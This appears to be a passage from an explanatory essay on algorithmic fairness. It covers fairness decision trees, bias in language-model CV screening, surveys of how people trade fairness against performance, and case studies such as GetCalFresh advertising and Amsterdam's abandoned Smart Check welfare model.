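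The question about the records can have an even larger effect. If the insurer says it can't tell which claims were fraudulent, the guidance is to compare selection rates rather than use metrics that rely on true outcomes. Ruf and Detyniecki mention reoffending as an outcome that nobody can observe immediately and that police may never detect. A court that followed this guidance might flag equal shares of Black and white defendants, which neither Northpointe nor ProPublica had proposed.

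If a policy favours equal representation, the company has to specify whether that means equal numbers or equal proportions. If ten women and two men apply for a job, equal numbers could mean interviewing two of each, while equal proportions could mean interviewing five women and one man. A company may also accept certain facts, such as an earlier conviction for fraud, as legitimate reasons for a gap, and someone has to decide which facts count.

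Some of these judgements would be easier with better evidence. If the insurer suspects that its investigators looked harder at younger customers than at older ones, it can investigate a random sample of claims from both groups. That would show whether their fraud rates differ, but not what to do if a past injustice had caused the difference. The tree also doesn't cover which groups to compare or how large a gap is acceptable.

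Ruf and Detyniecki don't claim the Compass makes the choice by itself. They call their insurance case a thought experiment and say other considerations could lead to a different result. The Compass's main benefit is the record it leaves. In *Explaining How Your AI System is Fair*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) suggest showing the public the path through the tree, with a reason at each step. Their example is a rapid Covid test that might work better for people under 60 than for older people. They illustrate the step about reliable records, where the answer is yes because a slower laboratory test can confirm the result. Few people would dispute that answer, but the company would have more trouble explaining to older patients why it had chosen one kind of error over another.

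An organisation can also choose a different flowchart. In *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) built one on twelve criteria, partly because the EU's AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness. If two flowcharts give different answers for the same product, a company could use whichever suits it and still publish full reasons for its decision.

### Building on someone else's model

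An employer that wants software to read job applications can now write instructions, called a *prompt*, for a general-purpose language model from a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It no longer has to train a model. The people who do this work come from many professions. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products this way, of whom only three were data scientists, four were designers and two worked in marketing.

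The model's maker chooses the training data and the feedback that teaches the model which answers are good. It may also publish rules for the model's behaviour. OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, rank the company's instructions above those of businesses that build on its models. The 2025 versions barred models from discriminating by protected traits when making formal decisions, except where the law requires it. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, lets businesses adjust Claude's behaviour but prohibits Claude from helping them discriminate illegally against its users. A job applicant whose CV an employer submits to Claude isn't a user in that sense, although Claude must also consider harm to people who aren't users. Neither company's rule on discrimination names a fairness metric.

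The employer decides what makes a good candidate, whether the model sees applicants' names, how many people to shortlist and whether a person checks the results. An experiment in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) suggests that other choices, which the employer may overlook, also matter.

Karvonen and Marks had language models screen CVs and compared the results for applicants of different races and sexes. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove the differences. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview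 rates then differed by up to 12%, and the instruction against bias no longer reliably removed the differences. Every gap favoured Black applicants over white ones or women over men.

An employer could cause such a gap without mentioning race or sex, just by pasting in a paragraph about its culture. The model's response to that paragraph comes from its training, but the developer hasn't seen the paragraph and may never have tested anything like it. The gap could therefore arise without either company wanting it. Its direction might mean that training against discrimination went too far, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

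The two companies also have different ways to fix it. Karvonen and Marks identified patterns in the models' internal calculations that represented race and sex, and neutralised them. This usually reduced the gaps to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%, with little loss of performance. An employer can do the same only if it can access the model's internal calculations, as it can with a model it has downloaded. If it pays for access to a commercial model over the internet, it has to rely on the maker, or change its prompt and test again.

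Testing is easier than it was for the teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed. An employer can run the same CV through its finished prompt many times under different names, without knowing any real applicant's race or sex. This would show whether the model reacts to a name, but not whether the employer's own demand for an unbroken work history excludes more women than men, because changing the name doesn't change the gap in the work history.

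## Whether the public and the people affected would choose differently

An employer who finds a gap between two groups still has to decide whether to accept it. It matters less who makes that decision if the public, or the job applicants, would decide the same way. Researchers have surveyed developers and the public about their priorities, and a few organisations have let people outside the development team help decide.

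### Developers and the public

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (who do small online tasks such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners. They dropped people who failed attention checks, which left 516, 607 and 140 in the three groups. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may have been more interested in ethics than the average developer.

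Respondents each picked the five values they considered most important from a list of 12. Among the public, 76% chose safety, more than chose any other value, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness and dignity more often.

The researchers also asked what developers should do when fairness and performance conflict. The public split almost evenly. Practitioners leaned further towards fairness, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for politics, sex, race and other characteristics. Politics mattered more, with liberals 15.5% more likely than conservatives to put fairness first. Of the practitioners, 52% called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public.

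This gives some support to Narayanan's suspicion that the public, if it decided openly, might accept larger disparities than fairness researchers would. But the survey described a fair system as one that treats everyone equally and works equally well for everyone. Northpointe and ProPublica could both have endorsed that description, so we can't infer from the answers whose side the public would take on COMPAS.

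Respondents tended to put performance first for medical diagnosis and film recommendations, and fairness first for loans and advertising. People who reported experiencing discrimination were no more likely than others to choose fairness over performance.

### Which kind of fairness people choose

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) tried to identify the fairness metric that best matches ordinary people's judgements. They recruited 100 crowdworkers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about skin cancer. Each participant compared up to 20 pairs of algorithms and said which algorithm in each pair was more discriminatory. For each pair, a chart showed the race and sex of ten imaginary people, what each algorithm predicted for them and what really happened.

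The choices of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario fitted demographic parity, which means flagging an equal share of each group. The researchers had expected most people to care about error rates in the crime scenario and equal accuracy in the cancer scenario. Liberals and conservatives differed little, although 74% of participants were liberal.

Demographic parity is also the easiest metric to see on a chart, because it doesn't require checking who really reoffended. To test this, the researchers calculated every metric for another 20 participants in each scenario. Demographic parity still fitted the choices of 17 of the 20 in the crime scenario, but only 9 of the 20 in the cancer scenario. The main experiment left out equal false positive rates, the measure at the centre of the COMPAS dispute. Both algorithms in each pair were equally accurate, so participants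 could object to unequal flags without giving up any accuracy.

A separate question did make equality costly. Participants chose among three algorithms:

| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Second | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Third | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Participants gave more weight to accuracy when the algorithm predicted skin cancer rather than flu severity, and when it affected jail time rather than bail. Moving from the first algorithm to the second is a real fairness tradeoff, since women gain one percentage point and men lose seven. The third algorithm is perfectly equal but worse than the second for both sexes, so choosing it is levelling down.

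Other experiments, such as *I think this is fair*, found less support for demographic parity. Srivastava and colleagues also cite research on loans in which people preferred a rule closer to calibration.

People's judgements also depend on why they think the groups differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about software that predicts cancer in two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that was 88% accurate for A and 78% for B.

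When participants had no information about the separate models, or the two were equally accurate, they preferred equal results. When the separate models differed in accuracy, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. This is odd, because a system that is 88% accurate for both races helps Race B without harming Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the original figures as a reference point. The preference for keeping the gap was clearest when the more accurate model had less training data, perhaps because participants then blamed the gap on the difficulty of the task rather than poor data collection.

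The participants came mainly from technical circles, including a university's computer science mailing lists, so they resemble developers more than the public. The experiment also varied accuracy as a stand-in for differences in risk. It therefore doesn't show how people would judge the unequal reoffending rates in Broward County.

### Sharing a budget between English and Spanish speakers

GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food aid, advertises on Google. In San Diego County, 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish at home, but they made up only about 7% of the applicants that Google's default settings brought in. Advertising to Spanish speakers costs more per applicant. In *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023) measured the difference and asked Americans how they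 would split the advertising budget.

The table shows what one day's budget would buy under the researchers' costlier estimate. The third row extends their calculation to the point where applicants match the poor population.

| Share spent on Spanish advertisements | English-speaking applicants | Spanish-speaking applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| About 41% | 24 | 7 | 31 |
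| All | 7 | 13 | 20 |

Of the 1,532 Democrats and Republicans in the survey, 626 saw choices based on the real advertising costs. When Spanish speakers were most expensive to reach, 27% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans preferred the split that produced the most applicants. The figures were almost the same when the cost difference was smaller. Most people in both parties would therefore give up some applicants to reach more Spanish speakers.

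Not all respondents wanted a Spanish-speaking share as high as 23%. When asked to choose between that share and the most applicants, about 58% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats chose the most applicants at the higher cost.

The researchers then asked respondents to choose between recruiting one Spanish speaker and recruiting several English speakers. This time, most Democrats and most Republicans chose the English speakers. One version of the question offered six English speakers, about twice the exchange rate implied by the table. But most people also chose the English speakers when offered only three.

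These answers can be consistent. The question about individuals leaves out the share of Spanish speakers the service already reaches, and someone may care more about that share than about any single applicant. Still, an agency could honestly report majority support for either policy, depending on which question it asked. Meier (2023), in *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs*, similarly finds that people judge public programmes intuitively, without weighing explicit tradeoffs, and that how officials present information probably affects those judgements.

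Some respondents may also have favoured one language group. When the researchers made English speakers the more expensive group instead, Republicans were still the most likely to maximise the number of English-speaking applicants, though most Republicans did not. The label "affirmative action" also mattered. Only 12% of Republicans supported affirmative action at work, far fewer than were willing to spend extra on Spanish speakers.

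GetCalFresh changed its advertising budget to raise the Spanish-speaking share to about 23%. The researchers had not translated the survey into Spanish or aimed it at people receiving food aid, so it provides little evidence of what the applicants themselves wanted.

### Models that vote for people

A survey can guide a single decision, such as a budget, but a food charity has to choose a recipient for every donation. In WeBuildAI, a project by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, people with a stake in one such charity trained models of their own preferences, and the project counted each model's output as a vote on who should get each donation. Srivastava and colleagues describe the method as learning individual preferences and combining them with tools from social choice theory, the study of voting rules.

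Suppose a donation could go to a nearby food pantry, one farther away, or the most distant one, which serves a poorer area. A donor's model and a volunteer driver's model both rank the nearby pantry first and the most distant one last. The model of someone who relies on donated food reverses that order. Each model gives two points to its first choice and one to its second.

| | Nearby pantry | Middle pantry | Distant pantry |
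|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Recipient's vote counts three times | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The nearby pantry wins if all votes count equally, but the distant one wins if the recipient's vote counts three times. Someone has to set those weights before the votes can be counted, and that choice may matter more than anything the models learn.

The method lets people influence thousands of decisions without attending a meeting about each one. But training a model on choices between individual recipients has the same weakness as the question about one Spanish speaker. It can miss people's preferences about how the charity distributes food overall, unless each choice also shows who has already received donations.

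### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients about a system for screening welfare applicants. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the person's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening.

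Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that in autumn 2021 officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age. But in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. They argued that using an algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

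The city went ahead. Its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Elected councillors heard about it only in March 2023, after years of work.

City staff also had to choose a fairness measure. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom that obtained the model and its results, calculated how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

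| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They rejected the measure in the last row, under which the model was harder on Dutch applicants, because they thought that measure gave too much weight to efficiency.

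The city's measure can give a different result from the false positive rate in the third row, though the two are easy to confuse. By these figures, about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would pass the city's test, but a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would have a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch one.

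To correct the first model, the data scientists reweighted its training data, giving less weight to people with non-Western nationalities whose applications had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. In tests, reweighting removed most of the gap by nationality but widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. It also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

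In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and the pattern of errors changed again.

| Groups compared | More often wrongly flagged by the first model | After reweighting | In the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and non-Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Men and women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Parents and others | Parents | Parents, by a wider margin | Parents |

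Smart Check also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging applications was probably too low. More than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but a low threshold would not explain why the bias had reversed.

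Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The project manager had wanted about another year to improve the algorithm. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said stopping was "a bit like no decision". The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

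Officials and benefit recipients were considering different questions. The officials asked how a model should distribute wrongful investigations, while the Participation Council asked whether the city should score applicants at all. Better metrics would probably not have settled that disagreement. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which even a right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in welfare AI and did not change their basic rejection of it.

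### Kiva's employees speak for borrowers

Kiva is an American nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers around the world. Its software recommends loans, so it affects which borrowers get money. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues held three workshops with nine employees to work out how Kiva could monitor the software's fairness (*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, 2026).

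One employee worried about "playing God" if Kiva told lenders which loans were most deserving. But if Kiva leaves the choice to lenders, borrowers with better photographs may do better. Another employee suggested rotating loans through the most visible positions, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. The two indicators of fairness that the groups chose most often were how many lenders became repeat users and how many loans got funded when they were close to their deadline or their target. No group could say how to combine its indicators into one judgement.

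No borrowers or lenders took part in the study. The researchers had no access to lenders' details, and recruiting borrowers in dozens of countries would have been difficult. Employees who work with borrowers know a lot about their problems, but they also work for Kiva. As the employees argued, returning lenders help borrowers as a whole, but any lending website would have its own reasons to count them, and the count doesn't show which borrowers are missing out.

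### Objections to asking people

Most survey respondents were willing to help Spanish speakers even if it meant fewer applications in total, which somewhat eases the common worry that majorities will vote to put the errors on minorities. But the respondents gave up nothing themselves by choosing this. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their experiments and say people might answer differently if the algorithm could be used on them.

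Researchers could test this by surveying food aid applicants in both languages and telling each person how the options would change their own chance of hearing about the programme. If English speakers still supported a larger Spanish-speaking share, there would be less reason to worry. If they didn't, a public body would need some way to protect the minority before it followed the majority's preference. Discrimination law provides some protection, and Wong's condition, which is to choose the option most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable, would provide more.

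Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues warn that even a participatory process run with good intentions may overrepresent the people who are most vocal or have the most time. Organisers can check for this by comparing participants' answers with those of a random sample of the people affected.

Critics also object that participants often have no power. Amsterdam's Participation Council could change the list of variables but could not stop the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, and blamed "too much emotion" about the benefits system. A better argument against giving such a body a veto is that if the council had blocked the model in 2022, caseworkers would have kept wrongly flagging women more often than men, and the city might never have measured it. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, replied that the council had always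 said the existing system was discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on different problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living.

Comparing projects where panels had a binding vote with similar projects where they only gave advice would help settle this. The comparison would have to include errors made by the models that go ahead and by the people who make the decisions when a panel blocks a model. Amsterdam collected figures on both, which few governments do.

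The most cynical possibility is that officials consult people to make a finished decision look legitimate. In July 2024, *Slimme Check* (Openresearch.amsterdam, 2024), listed in a Dutch university's research database, credited the Participation Council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. The listing doesn't mention that the council had asked the city to stop. The credit is accurate because members did change the design, but a reader could easily conclude that benefit recipients had approved of it.

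In Amsterdam's defence, its openness also helped its critics. The city released several versions of the model and ran tests for the journalists. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

Before consulting anyone, a public body could publish which decisions are still open and what would make it abandon the project, so that its intentions are easier to judge. IEAI (2025), a research institute that ran a separate participation project in Amsterdam, likewise recommends setting clear objectives so that participants know what to expect. Outsiders could then check how often objections changed the result across many projects. Amsterdam continued for 20 months after benefit recipients asked it to stop, and ended the pilot once its own figures showed a bias that Groot Wassink could not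 defend to other politicians.
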